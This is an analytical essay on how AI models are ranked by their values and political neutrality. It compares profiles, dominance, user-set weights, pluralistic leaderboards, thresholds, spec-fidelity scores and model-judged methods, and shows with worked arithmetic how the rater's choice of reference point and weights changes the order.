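Some of these kinds of neutrality conflict. A model that gives everyone the same answer does well on uniform neutrality and badly on reflective neutrality, and a model that adapts to each user's politics does the reverse. A rater who calls a model "most neutral" therefore needs to say which kind of neutrality they mean. The test of matched requests by Phan and colleagues, for example, measures something close to uniform neutrality, but the rater must still decide which requests match. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a uniformly neutral model would express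 similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, but many people would say that the two men deserve different treatment.

Fisher and colleagues then compared models. They chose a desired type of response for each kind of question, called those choices subjective, and found that GPT-4o came closest overall. For statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer rather than a balanced one, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. They wanted models to refuse highly harmful requests, and GPT-4o refused them all, while DeepSeek's R1 failed to refuse 83%. GPT-4o also labelled the responses, including its own, and people who checked a small sample agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are mainly useful as an example of how to compare models against declared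 targets.

For public use, Fisher and colleagues prefer a "Political Nutrition Label" to a ranking. It would list a model's leanings separately, for instance on economic and social questions, and describe possible sources of bias, such as the training data and the people who rated answers. Labels would differ by country and language. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on them.

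Publishing nothing would also have political effects. If silence favours the stronger side, here it favours the developers, who already decide how their models treat contested questions. LaCroix and Luccioni make a similar complaint about AI research in general. They point to a study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, which found that researchers rarely stated the values behind their work and that 79% of the papers had authors with ties to corporations.

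This is a good argument for publishing measurements but a weaker one for ranking models, because separate scores would expose a developer's choices at least as well as a ranking does. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluators should describe what values a model shows and how its answers vary, without reducing them to a single verdict. A ranking may still put more pressure on developers, because they don't want to explain why their model came last.

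## The case for replacing the single order

Some people who want to compare models' values publicly would keep the scores but drop the single ranking. Buyers need models for different purposes, so one ranking is unlikely to suit them all. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) add in *Value Compass Benchmarks* that different models do best on different values, which may have no common scale. On this view, the public should see how models compare, but the rater shouldn't decide for everyone which differences matter most.

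The proposed replacements range from publishing every score separately to checking each model against its own developer's promises. All of them still require the rater to make some judgement about values, and readers can easily turn most of them back into a single ranking.

### Profiles

A value profile reports a model's scores on several dimensions without adding them up. Yao and colleagues built the platform behind Yi's leaderboard, which profiles 33 models on 27 dimensions. The dimensions come from four value systems:

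- ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as self-direction and benevolence
- the five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) of a theory that treats them as innate
- six traits that researchers found by applying the methods of personality psychology to language models
- six domains of safety, such as toxic content

The platform avoids questionnaires because a model may give the approved answer and still not act on it. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both scored implausibly high on moral questionnaires and much lower on open-ended prompts. The platform instead collects free-text replies and uses two language models to identify the values each one expresses. The larger model picks out general ideas, such as encouraging people to succeed, and the smaller, specially trained model matches those ideas to a value such as achievement.

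Another program writes the prompts. It looks for situations that bring out values and on which the models differ as much as possible, and it writes new ones as models change. This solves a problem with a fixed test, which had given DeepSeek R1 and a Gemini model very similar scores. But it also exaggerates differences, because two models that agree on 95 dilemmas out of 100 will look far apart if the test concentrates on the other five. A reader can't tell from the chart alone how often the difference would come up.

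Users can then combine the scores for themselves. They choose the dimensions, give each a weight, and pick a social welfare function, a formula that economists use to combine many people's wellbeing into one figure. Here the dimensions take the place of the people. With scores $s_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, three common versions are

$$\text{average} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \text{Bernoulli–Nash} = \prod_i s_i^{w_i}, \qquad \text{Rawlsian} = \min_i s_i$$

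Bernoulli–Nash penalises lopsided scores, and the simplest Rawlsian rule looks only at the weakest one. The choice can matter as much as the weights. Take three invented models and weight candour and caution equally:

| Model | Candour | Caution | Average | Bernoulli–Nash | Rawlsian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 30 |
| Y | 70 | 45 | 57.5 | 56.1 | 45 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 |

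X wins on the average, Y on Bernoulli–Nash and Z on the Rawlsian rule.

Many visitors will probably never change these settings. The platform's main page shows an overall ranking, which averages all the dimensions by default, even though the researchers behind it object to single scores. The average is also hard to interpret, because a higher score on self-direction raises it as much as a higher score on conformity, although these two Schwartz values led o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 towards opposite advice about schooling. A rater could leave out the overall score, as the World Bank now does when it compares countries' business rules, but would still have chosen which 27 things to measure.

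The separate scores may not be very stable either. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several language models rate the same texts from −10 to 10 on each of Schwartz's values. The ratings of a single text spanned 7.1 points on average, and the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value 48% of the time. Kim and colleagues then asked the models to compare several texts by how strongly they expressed the value, and converted the answers into scores with a generalised form of the Bradley–Terry model. The average span fell to 2.8 points and the disagreement rate to 29%. A profile is therefore likely to be more reliable if it places each model relative to fixed reference texts than if it uses a judge model's direct ratings.

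### Dominance

A rater can use profiles to rank some pairs of models without weighting the dimensions. If model A scores at least as well as model B on every dimension and better on at least one, A dominates B, and anyone who accepts the dimensions should prefer A. If neither dominates, the rater leaves the pair unordered.

The test of covert political bias by Phan and colleagues shows how this works with real scores. It matches 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, or gun control with Second Amendment rights. Five request templates ask the model to say how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, which makes 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 pairs of requests. A judge model scores the replies in two ways:

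- For sentiment consistency, the judge reads both replies in a pair together. It looks for 38 techniques of slanting, such as hedging only one side's claims, and decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- For helpfulness consistency, the judge reads each reply separately and marks it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

Phan and colleagues convert both measures to percentages. They use two because a model can score well on either one alone without being both helpful and even-handed. A model that hedges everything treats the sides alike but helps nobody, while one that argues whatever the user asks is helpful to everyone but slants its language each time.

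The second measure has a misleading name. Because the judge marks replies one at a time, the measure captures how helpful a model is rather than whether it helps both sides equally. If the three marks count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that fully helps the left and never helps the right scores 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both sides.

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the leading models scored as follows:

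| Model | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 |

Grok 4.1 Fast dominates every other model in the table. One model dominates the other in 11 of the 21 possible pairs, but in none of the pairs among Gemini, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral. Those four, in that order, run from most to least consistent in tone and from least to most helpful.

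Phan and colleagues order them anyway, by averaging the two columns. GPT-5.5 gets 57.2, Mistral 57.0, Gemini 56.6 and DeepSeek 56.0. Nothing in the data requires equal weights, though. If sentiment has weight $w$ and helpfulness has weight $1-w$, the combined scores are:

- Mistral: 82.9 − 51.8*w*
- DeepSeek: 78.8 − 45.6*w*
- GPT-5.5: 76.3 − 38.3*w*
- Gemini: 72.8 − 32.3*w*

Mistral and GPT-5.5 tie at a weight of about 0.49, where 6.6 = 13.5*w*. GPT-5.5 and Gemini tie at about 0.58, where 3.5 = 6*w*. Mistral is therefore the best of the four below 0.49, GPT-5.5 between 0.49 and 0.58, and Gemini above 0.58. DeepSeek never leads, because it beats GPT-5.5 only below 0.34 and Mistral only above 0.66. GPT-5.5 leads only in a narrow range of weights, which happens to include one half.

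Dominance avoids this problem, but it still depends on the judge. Phan and colleagues had three other models judge the replies again, leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast. They report that the ranking survives, and the model they trained did come first every time, but the others changed places. GPT-5.5 has the best average of the four only when GPT-5.5 is the judge. With Gemini as judge, DeepSeek and Mistral both dominate GPT-5.5, and with DeepSeek as judge, DeepSeek dominates Mistral. Among the six leading models in this check, no model dominates another under all four judges. Some of the reversals involve differences of less than half a point, so a rater who allowed for margins of error would find fewer contradictions but also reach fewer verdicts.

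Scores also depend on which version of a model the rater tests. Anthropic adds standing instructions about even-handedness to conversations on its website, but not to requests that other software sends directly to the model. With those instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average barely changed (51.8% to 51.6%), so a table with one score per model would not have shown the large change in behaviour. Claude also scores above Grok 4.1 Fast on sentiment with the instructions, so Grok no longer dominates it.

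Adding dimensions makes dominance rarer. If the scores on $n$ dimensions were unrelated, the chance that one of two models dominated the other would be $2^{1-n}$. That is one in two for two dimensions, one in 16 for five, and about one in 67 million for the 27 on the Value Compass platform. Real scores tend to rise and fall together to some extent, which makes dominance likelier than this, but with many dimensions one model would still rarely dominate another.

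The format also endorses one end of each dimension as better. Some people think a chatbot should decline to write one-sided attacks on a religion or a politician, so they would count lower helpfulness scores as better. With that dimension reversed, Claude Opus 4.7 dominates GPT-5.5, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok 4.3. A journalist would struggle to make a list out of a diagram that shows only which models dominate which, but if the scores appear beside it, anyone can average them to produce one.

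### Weights chosen by the user

If no set of weights is right for everyone, the rater can let readers set their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has done this for national wellbeing since 2011. Its Better Life Index scores countries on eleven topics, such as housing, health and income, and visitors decide how much each one counts.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool for AI models from 135,634 votes on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having users choose between pairs of replies. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI, so the site's overall ranking gives that much weight to programmers' needs, although nobody decided that it should. The order changes with the task. None of Anthropic's eight models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

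The votes also show why pooled preferences are a poor guide to values. Jung and colleagues found 81 contests about political or historical disputes in which one reply took a position, the other set out several viewpoints, and the voter chose a winner. The reply that took a position won 54% of the time, too close to half to show a preference either way. A ranking based on such votes could change if different people voted.

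In the tool, users select topics, give extra weight to some, read sample prompts and watch the ranking change. Ten people with experience of AI tried it by choosing among ten models for a specific job. One gave less weight to a test on comparing decimals because students could do that without help. Another ignored a model's perfect record in mathematics education because it was based on very few comparisons. The same participant planned to show colleagues the final ranking to explain why the chosen model suited them best. So buyers will turn this format back into a list, but the list will reflect priorities they chose and can defend. The study was small, though, and the participants weighted tasks rather than values.

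Jung and colleagues warn that users' weights may reflect narrow aims, incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases. Someone who wants a model that agrees with them could adjust the weights until the tool recommended it. Weights can also mislead careful users, because their effect depends on the scale of the scores. If Phan and colleagues had reported sentiment consistency out of 200 instead of 100, equal weights would in effect give it two-thirds of the total weight, and Gemini would replace GPT-5.5 as the best of the four.

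Journalists are likely to report whatever order appears when the page loads, so the default weights matter more than the freedom to change them. A rater could wait to show an order until the visitor sets the weights. It could also publish the share of possible weights at which each model leads. Of the four models above, Mistral leads at 49% of possible weights, Gemini at 42%, GPT-5.5 at 9% and DeepSeek at none.

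### Rankings that represent minorities

User-chosen weights deal with disagreement by giving each user a different list. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a single list designed so that every large group of users finds a model it likes near the top. The paper criticizes LMArena's Bradley–Terry ranking, which treats all votes as if they came from one average person.

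They illustrate the problem with six models, *a* to *f*, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models *abcdef* and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order, *fedcba*. The second population has ten equal groups, with these rankings:

*abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb*

In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pairing by 60% to 40%, so a Bradley–Terry fit produces the same list, *abcdef*, for both. If each person tries the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the first find only the three models they like least.

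Haghtalab and colleagues rule out such lists with a condition called local stability. Let $W_k$ be the top $k$ models on the list. For each $k$, no model $x$ outside $W_k$ may satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{a user prefers } x \text{ to every model in } W_k) > \frac{1}{k}$$

In the first population, 40% of users prefer *f* to everything above it. This is within the limits for $k = 1$ (100%) and $k = 2$ (50%) but exceeds the limit for $k = 3$ (33.3%), so the list fails. Moving *f* to third place gives *abfcde*, which passes at every $k$ because the top three now include everyone's favourite.

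The two populations have identical totals for every pair, so no method can tell them apart from those totals. Doing so requires several comparisons from the same person. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm collects these, chooses a few models, finds the users who are still badly served, and chooses the next models for them. It selects which models each user should compare while it runs, so a website can't simply run it on old votes.

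The proven guarantee for the algorithm is modest. When it picks a set of $k$ models, the share of users who would all prefer the same outside model stays below roughly $16/k$, which is no restriction until $k$ exceeds 16. The bound for a complete ranking is looser. The simulation results are more encouraging. In simulations with 20 leading models and a population based on LMArena votes, the new rankings always stayed within the limit, while the Bradley–Terry list broke it for the top four and top five when users within each group had similar tastes. But the simulated groups differed in the tasks they brought, such as coding or writing, so the experiment doesn't show how often disagreements about values would cause the same failure.

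Using local stability to rank models by their values means accepting that any large enough group deserves a model it likes, whatever the group wants. In the example, *f* ranks third although 60% of people consider it the worst of the six. If *f* were a chatbot that flattered one political party, the ranking would promote it because that party's supporters liked it. People who think chatbots should be even-handed would reasonably object.

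Readers would also misunderstand the order, since third place normally means third best. A rater could more safely publish the top few as an unordered set and describe them as models that between them suit most people. One of Haghtalab and colleagues' methods builds its ranking in blocks, so a rater could show the models in each block as tied.

### Thresholds and tiers

A rater could instead set a minimum standard and publish only which models meet it. This works best for conduct that people firmly agree about, such as refusing to help plan a murder. Developers whose models already meet the standard gain nothing from tiny improvements, so they stop competing over tenths of a point. The pressure to improve falls on developers whose models narrowly miss it.

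Thresholds also allow choices that no weighting would produce. A buyer might require at least 33% on sentiment consistency and then take the most helpful model that qualifies. Among the four models that don't dominate one another, this buyer would choose DeepSeek, which doesn't rank first under any weighting.

However, the rater has to choose the pass mark, and absolute marks vary a good deal between judges. If the standard were 35% for sentiment and 70% for helpfulness, the judge would determine which of the six models that Phan and colleagues tested with all four judges met it. With GPT-5.5 as judge, GPT-5.5 and Gemini would pass. With Claude Opus 4.7, those two and DeepSeek would pass. With Gemini or DeepSeek, none would. A published standard would need to name its judge model and keep using it, or define the pass mark by comparison with sample replies.

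Tiers can use several score thresholds, as EuroSafeAI's letter grades do, or group models whose scores are too close to separate. LMArena shows ties in its ranking when the margins of error overlap, but such ties don't always sort models into distinct groups. If three models have ranges of 50–54, 53–57 and 56–60, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third is clearly ahead of the first. Any tier that keeps both ties will also put the first and third together.

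Pass marks are harder to turn into a full ranking than scores are, although a journalist can still rank models by how many standards each one meets. The headline would probably be about the models that failed. That is fair if the standard covers something most people consider essential, but not if the rater just picked a round number as the pass mark.

### Holding developers to their own principles

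A rater can also leave the choice of values to developers and check whether their models behave as promised. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, each describing how the company's models should behave. A fidelity score is the share of test cases in which a model follows its own developer's document.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how faithfully three companies' models follow their own company's rules. It split each company's document into separate statements, used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, and kept 20 for each statement. The company's model answered the prompts and then judged whether its own answers complied. This is a lenient test, because the company supplies the rules, the answers and the judge. Anthropic scored 81.6% on 49 statements, OpenAI 75.9% on 46, and Google 64% on 23.

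The main objection is that the developer with the vaguest or least demanding principles will win. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, wants developers to publish evidence that their models follow their principles, but concedes that the pressure to do well could lead developers to write vague principles or leave out difficult ones. In Ahmed and colleagues' results, Google had the shortest set of rules and came last, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this worry. But this is weak evidence, because Google's rules were written in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan says it is unclear whether they still apply to the company's models.

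Testing different companies' models against the same document is more informative. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did, so Anthropic's higher fidelity score is unlikely to come only from having an easier document.

Detailed principles do lower a developer's score, though. OpenAI's Model Spec required models to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for breaking the second requirement, although CPR could save the person's life. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec and confirmed five conflicts in which no answer can satisfy both rules. For instance, a user might ask a model to add comments to code that contains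 a syntax error, and to return only code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires code that runs. Five conflicts among so many rules would probably lower a score only slightly, so overly literal judging looks like the bigger problem.

Vague principles affect a developer's score less predictably, because they can help or hurt it depending on who judges. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model by telling it to be "just", and judges may differ in their answers. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five judge models sometimes disagreed about whether a reply complied with a rule, and guidance on how to interpret the rule reduced the disagreement. The risk of an inflated score is greatest when a model judges itself, because it may interpret the rule in the same convenient way when replying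 and when judging. Ahmed and colleagues found little sign of this, since the average score from three companies' judges was close to the score from each company's own judge.

Omission is a more serious weakness, because a developer that publishes nothing has no fidelity score and can't come last. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025) found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A rater could close this gap by listing such developers as failing to disclose, and by showing beside each score how much the document covers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to give regulators a specification for each model, but that doesn't make the specification public.

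Fidelity scores are easiest to interpret when one document covers every model in the comparison. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Part of the rise occurred because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. They advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often similar situations arise, and recommend comparing models section by section. For models from different companies, the nearest equivalent is a grid that scores every model against every document, which Ahmed and colleagues also produced.

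A fidelity percentage rewards only consistency with documents that, as Lawfare notes, mostly come from the AI companies' own employees. A company that promised a partisan chatbot and delivered one would get a perfect score. Journalists could still rank models by these percentages as easily as by any others, and readers might mistake the top scorer for the most ethical model.

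## What a ranking endorses

Which model comes closest to a named standard is a matter of fact, but measurement can't settle which standard to use, and a different standard can put the same models in a different order. Raters are therefore only partly right when they describe their work as purely measurement, as they often do.

### Choices that carry a judgement

Even a rater who wants only to describe has to decide at least six things that the models' answers can't settle:

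- Dimensions. The ADL (2026), or Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tests how well models detect extremism, bias against Jews, and bias against Zionists and Zionism. Someone who regards opposition to Zionism as an ordinary political opinion would leave that part out.
- Direction. A church and a secularist group could agree on how religious each model's answers are and disagree about which end of the list is the top.
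- Reference point. If neither end is best, the rater has to pick a position in between, unless a government sets one.
- Population. Public opinion depends on which public the rater asks. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with people in 30 countries, and chose not to weight the countries by population, so that the largest wouldn't drive the results. A rater who wanted every European to count equally would have done the opposite.
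- Weights. A small change in weights can reorder models with different strengths, as with GPT-5.5 and Mistral on political consistency.
- Refusals. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. Leaving them out lifts GPT-5.2 from ninth to seventh of the ten models, although the gaps are small. Phan and colleagues mark refusals as unhelpful, while Anthropic's test of even-handedness accepts a model that declines unacceptable requests from both sides.

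### How the reference point decides the order

The reference point has the most visible effect, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose three models lie on a scale from 0 to 1, which might run from left-wing to right-wing. A is at 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.9. The rater chooses a reference point *r* and ranks the models by their distance from it, $|x - r|$, with the closest first. Two models tie when *r* is exactly halfway between them, so the order can change only at three places:

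- A and B tie at (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35.
- A and C tie at (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55.
- B and C tie at (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70.

| Reference point | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | A | B | C |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | B | A | C |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | B | C | A |
| Above 0.70 | C | B | A |

Any of the three models can rank first without any change in their answers, and moving the reference point from 0.34 to 0.36 is enough to change which one does. A list that runs from "most" to "least" is the special case where the reference point lies beyond all the models, so only the top and bottom rows apply.

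Only four of the six possible orders of three models appear here. The other two put B last, which can't happen because at least one of the outer models is further from the reference point than B is, wherever that point lies. Kamiya and Takemura (2002) prove in *Characterization of Rankings Generated by Linear Discriminant Analysis* that with more dimensions, too, an item surrounded by the others can never come last. A developer that only wanted to avoid last place could therefore keep its model's values in the middle of its competitors' values, whatever those were.

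With *n* models on a line, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with one midpoint. Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2005), in *Arrangements and Ranking Patterns*, move the reference point along the line from left to right. Each time it passes a midpoint, two neighbours in the ranking swap places, so there are at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 1 possible orders. There are fewer if some midpoints coincide. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, show that the number falls to 2*n* − 2 when the items are equally spaced.

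Good and Tideman proved the general result in *Stirling numbers and a geometric structure from voting theory* (1977), where the items are candidates and the reference point is a voter. Bennett and Hays had already found the same count, according to *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025). In *d* dimensions, the largest possible number of orders is

$$\sum_{k=n-d}^{n} s(n,k)$$

where $s(n,k)$, a Stirling number of the first kind, counts the ways to rearrange *n* items in exactly *k* closed loops. For one dimension, the sum is the formula above. With *n* − 1 dimensions, every order is possible unless the models happen to line up in some special way.

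| Models | Most orders, one dimension | Most orders, two dimensions | All conceivable orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 46 | 916 | 3,628,800 |
| 25 | 301 | 42,851 | about 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

These counts allow any reference point, but nobody would defend most of those points. An order is fairly secure if every standard that people do defend produces it. Rozado's ranking of political bias is an example. All 20 models leaned left, so if we treat their scores as positions on a single line, the political centre and every point to the right of it give the same order. But this means the least biased models are also the most right-wing ones, and a reader can't tell from the order alone which of the two the rater was looking for. The two rankings could differ only if they included a model to the right of centre.

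### The midpoint between two sides

The political midpoint seems a modest choice because it favours neither camp. Phan and colleagues used it to train a model, but not to produce their table of leading models. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A judge model placed the trained model's answers between these two examples on a scale from 1 to 5, and an answer at 3 earned the highest reward. The reward also depended on helpfulness, so a neutral but unhelpful answer earned little.

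The midpoint then depends on how strongly worded each example is. On the scale above, examples at 0 and 1 have a midpoint of 0.5, which puts B first. If the right-wing example were milder, at 0.6, the midpoint would fall to 0.3 and A would come first. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model would learn any such imbalance as its definition of "balanced". They audited examples from several leading models before choosing which to use, but haven't tested examples written by people.

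Even a correctly placed midpoint between two camps can be far from what most people think. If 80% of the public supports a policy, a model that gives both sides equal support is closer to the minority than the average citizen is. Phan and colleagues write that the midpoint "is not necessarily the consensus position". They suggest that developers might aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate and then recommend policy. The midpoint also moves over time. If one party became more extreme, the midpoint would shift towards it, and a model whose answers stayed the same would start to look biased towards the other party.

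Phan and colleagues limit the damage by applying their method only to contested questions, not consensus positions, but someone still has to decide which questions are contested. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* when they built a test of how well models judge other people's writing. Their annotators sorted issues into "consensus" and "pluralism". An acceptable answer on a consensus issue had to stay firm on "correct values", while one on a pluralism issue had to include the main perspectives and respect local sensitivities.

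Separating settled questions from open ones is hard because people in different countries disagree about which are which. Chen and colleagues had Gemini play judges from ten national backgrounds and assess 500 answers. Every pair of these simulated judges agreed less than 90% of the time, and the Arab and German judges agreed less than 70% of the time. Simulated judges may exaggerate national stereotypes, but the researchers give an example of a real disagreement. Many Americans treat gay rights as a matter of individual rights, while many people in Arab countries see a violation of moral codes. A rater takes a side by calling this issue either settled or open.

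### Whose average?

The Economist compared models with national averages instead. According to long extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post, the magazine gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than 100 countries since 1981. It then placed models and countries on the same map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (an emphasis on personal freedom). Most models landed in the same quarter of the map as the Western democracies, but gave more secular and more individualistic answers than those countries. Grok was an exception, combining self-expression with much more traditional answers.

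The map doesn't rank the models, because no country on it is marked as correct. But readers can rank the 25 models by choosing a best position and measuring each model's distance from it, which could produce up to 42,851 different rankings. Some readers chose a position immediately. The blog's author compared the models with American voters, found them closer to Biden's supporters than to Trump's, and called the difference a bias. In *AI Worldviews*, Tunguz suggested that companies might add worldview to the requirements they send to AI suppliers. Those buyers would need the map, because a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's position. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen are close together on it, while two DeepSeek models are far apart.

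*Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes continuously comparing models with national averages from surveys in different countries, so that regulators can ask developers whether their systems match a particular society's values.

A country's average can be a poor description of the people who live there. Wightman and colleagues tested this with the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024. They asked each of ten models 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and took its most common answers. They then compared these with the answers of 50,116 people. For one question, the score is

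$$1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

where $a_p$ is the person's answer, $a_m$ the model's, and $R$ the number of options. If a person picks 2 on a five-point scale and a model picks 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaging over all the questions shows how close one model is to one person.

The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.09. They were also closer to richer and better-educated people, and closer to Protestants than to Muslims or Orthodox Christians by 0.05. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individuals' scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as education, income and religion, raised this to at most 43%. That left more than half of the variation unexplained, so a model that matched the Bulgarian average exactly could still be far from many Bulgarians.

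The choice of questions matters too. When Wightman and colleagues looked only at 21 questions about personal values, such as how much a respondent resembles a person described in a sentence or two, country explained much less for most models. People can share abstract values and disagree about the policies that follow from them. Neither set of questions is more correct, as Wightman and colleagues note, but a rater has to choose one.

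Averaging closeness over many people also tends to reward models for choosing the middle option. Suppose respondents are spread evenly over a five-point scale. A model that answers 3 is 1.2 points from them on average and scores 0.76, while a model that answers 1 is 2 points away on average and scores 0.60. If half the population answers 1 and the other half answers 5, every possible answer scores 0.60, so a model that answers 3, which nobody chose, ties with one that answers 1 and matches half the population exactly.

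This probably affects the real scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model tend to pick the middle option, and they have the two highest averages, 0.745 and 0.708. Wightman and colleagues checked whether people's tendency to give extreme answers could explain the study's findings about social groups, and concluded that it mostly couldn't. That check doesn't make the scores safe for ranking models. The researchers focus on averages across all ten models, partly to avoid centring a single model or company, but their table gives each model's score. Anyone could sort it and report that Claude Opus 4.7 matches Europeans' values best.

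### Letting the models judge one another

A rater could try to avoid choosing a human population by having the models do the judging. Chang, Piff and colleagues, in *EigenBench*, developed a method for this at Cornell University, and describe it as "an unbiased metric for value alignment". It works as follows:

1. The rater writes a constitution, a short list of principles such as compassion and generosity.
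2. Each model replies to a range of scenarios without seeing the constitution.
3. Every model then acts as a judge. It sees pairs of anonymous replies and picks the one that fits the constitution better.
4. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties turns each judge's choices into shares of trust that add up to 1.
5. The final scores weight each judge's verdicts by that judge's own score.

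In the last step, if $T_{ij}$ is the share of trust that judge *i* places in model *j*, the scores $t$ have to satisfy

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

The idea comes from Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts more. Here the assumption is that kinder models are better judges of kindness.

An invented example shows what the weighting does. X and Y have similar tastes, and Z disagrees with them:

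| Judge | Trust in X | Trust in Y | Trust in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If every judge counted equally, X and Y would each score 0.37 and Z would score 0.27. With the weighting, X and Y each score 0.40 and Z scores 0.20, because X and Y rate Z low and Z's differing ratings therefore count for less. This is an improvement if Z really is unkind, but if X and Y agree only because their developers trained them in similar ways, the method has given more weight to a habit they share.

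Chang and colleagues tested whether their method gives correct results when there are known answers to check against. They applied it to 448 difficult science questions without giving any model the answers. The resulting ranking of 15 models put only 12 of the 105 pairs in the wrong order, which would almost never happen by chance. This is good evidence that models' pooled judgement can track knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about values, because there is no answer key for checking a ranking of kindness. Seven human volunteers also acted as judges, and on average they differed from the models about as much as from one another. That suggests the models' judgements aren't especially strange, though seven people are a small sample.

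This method also leaves the choice of standard to the rater. The longer paper, *EigenBench* (2025), uses constitutions for universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature apart from its usefulness to people. It describes the last two as "narrower and more controversial" and acknowledges that reasonable judges could disagree about whether a reply shows genuine care. The rater also has to decide what instructions the models receive. When the researchers gave five models five different personas, the personas accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the models for 21%. A method may be unbiased in that it doesn't favour the model that helped write the constitution, but it can still measure closeness to a partisan document.

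### Standards that take a side

Advocacy groups choose their standards openly. For the ADL's index, people and AI systems assessed more than 25,000 conversations with six models under 37 headings. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives the overall scores as Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. The ADL wants companies to improve and doesn't present the index as neutral. In JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*, Daniel Kelley of the ADL complains that social media companies began to invest in tackling antisemitism too late.

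Gloo (2025), a Colorado technology company that serves churches and other faith groups, publishes two sets of scores. Its general benchmark covers seven aspects of a flourishing life: character, happiness, faith, relationships, finances, health and meaning. Its Christian benchmark covers the same seven but, according to Gloo's *Your AI Has a Worldview. We Measured It*, rewards biblical grounding, theological coherence and moral clarity, as well as neutrality where that is appropriate. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives June scores on both for five models that it had also tested the previous December:

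| Model | General | Christian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 84 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79 | 64 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 79 | 65 |
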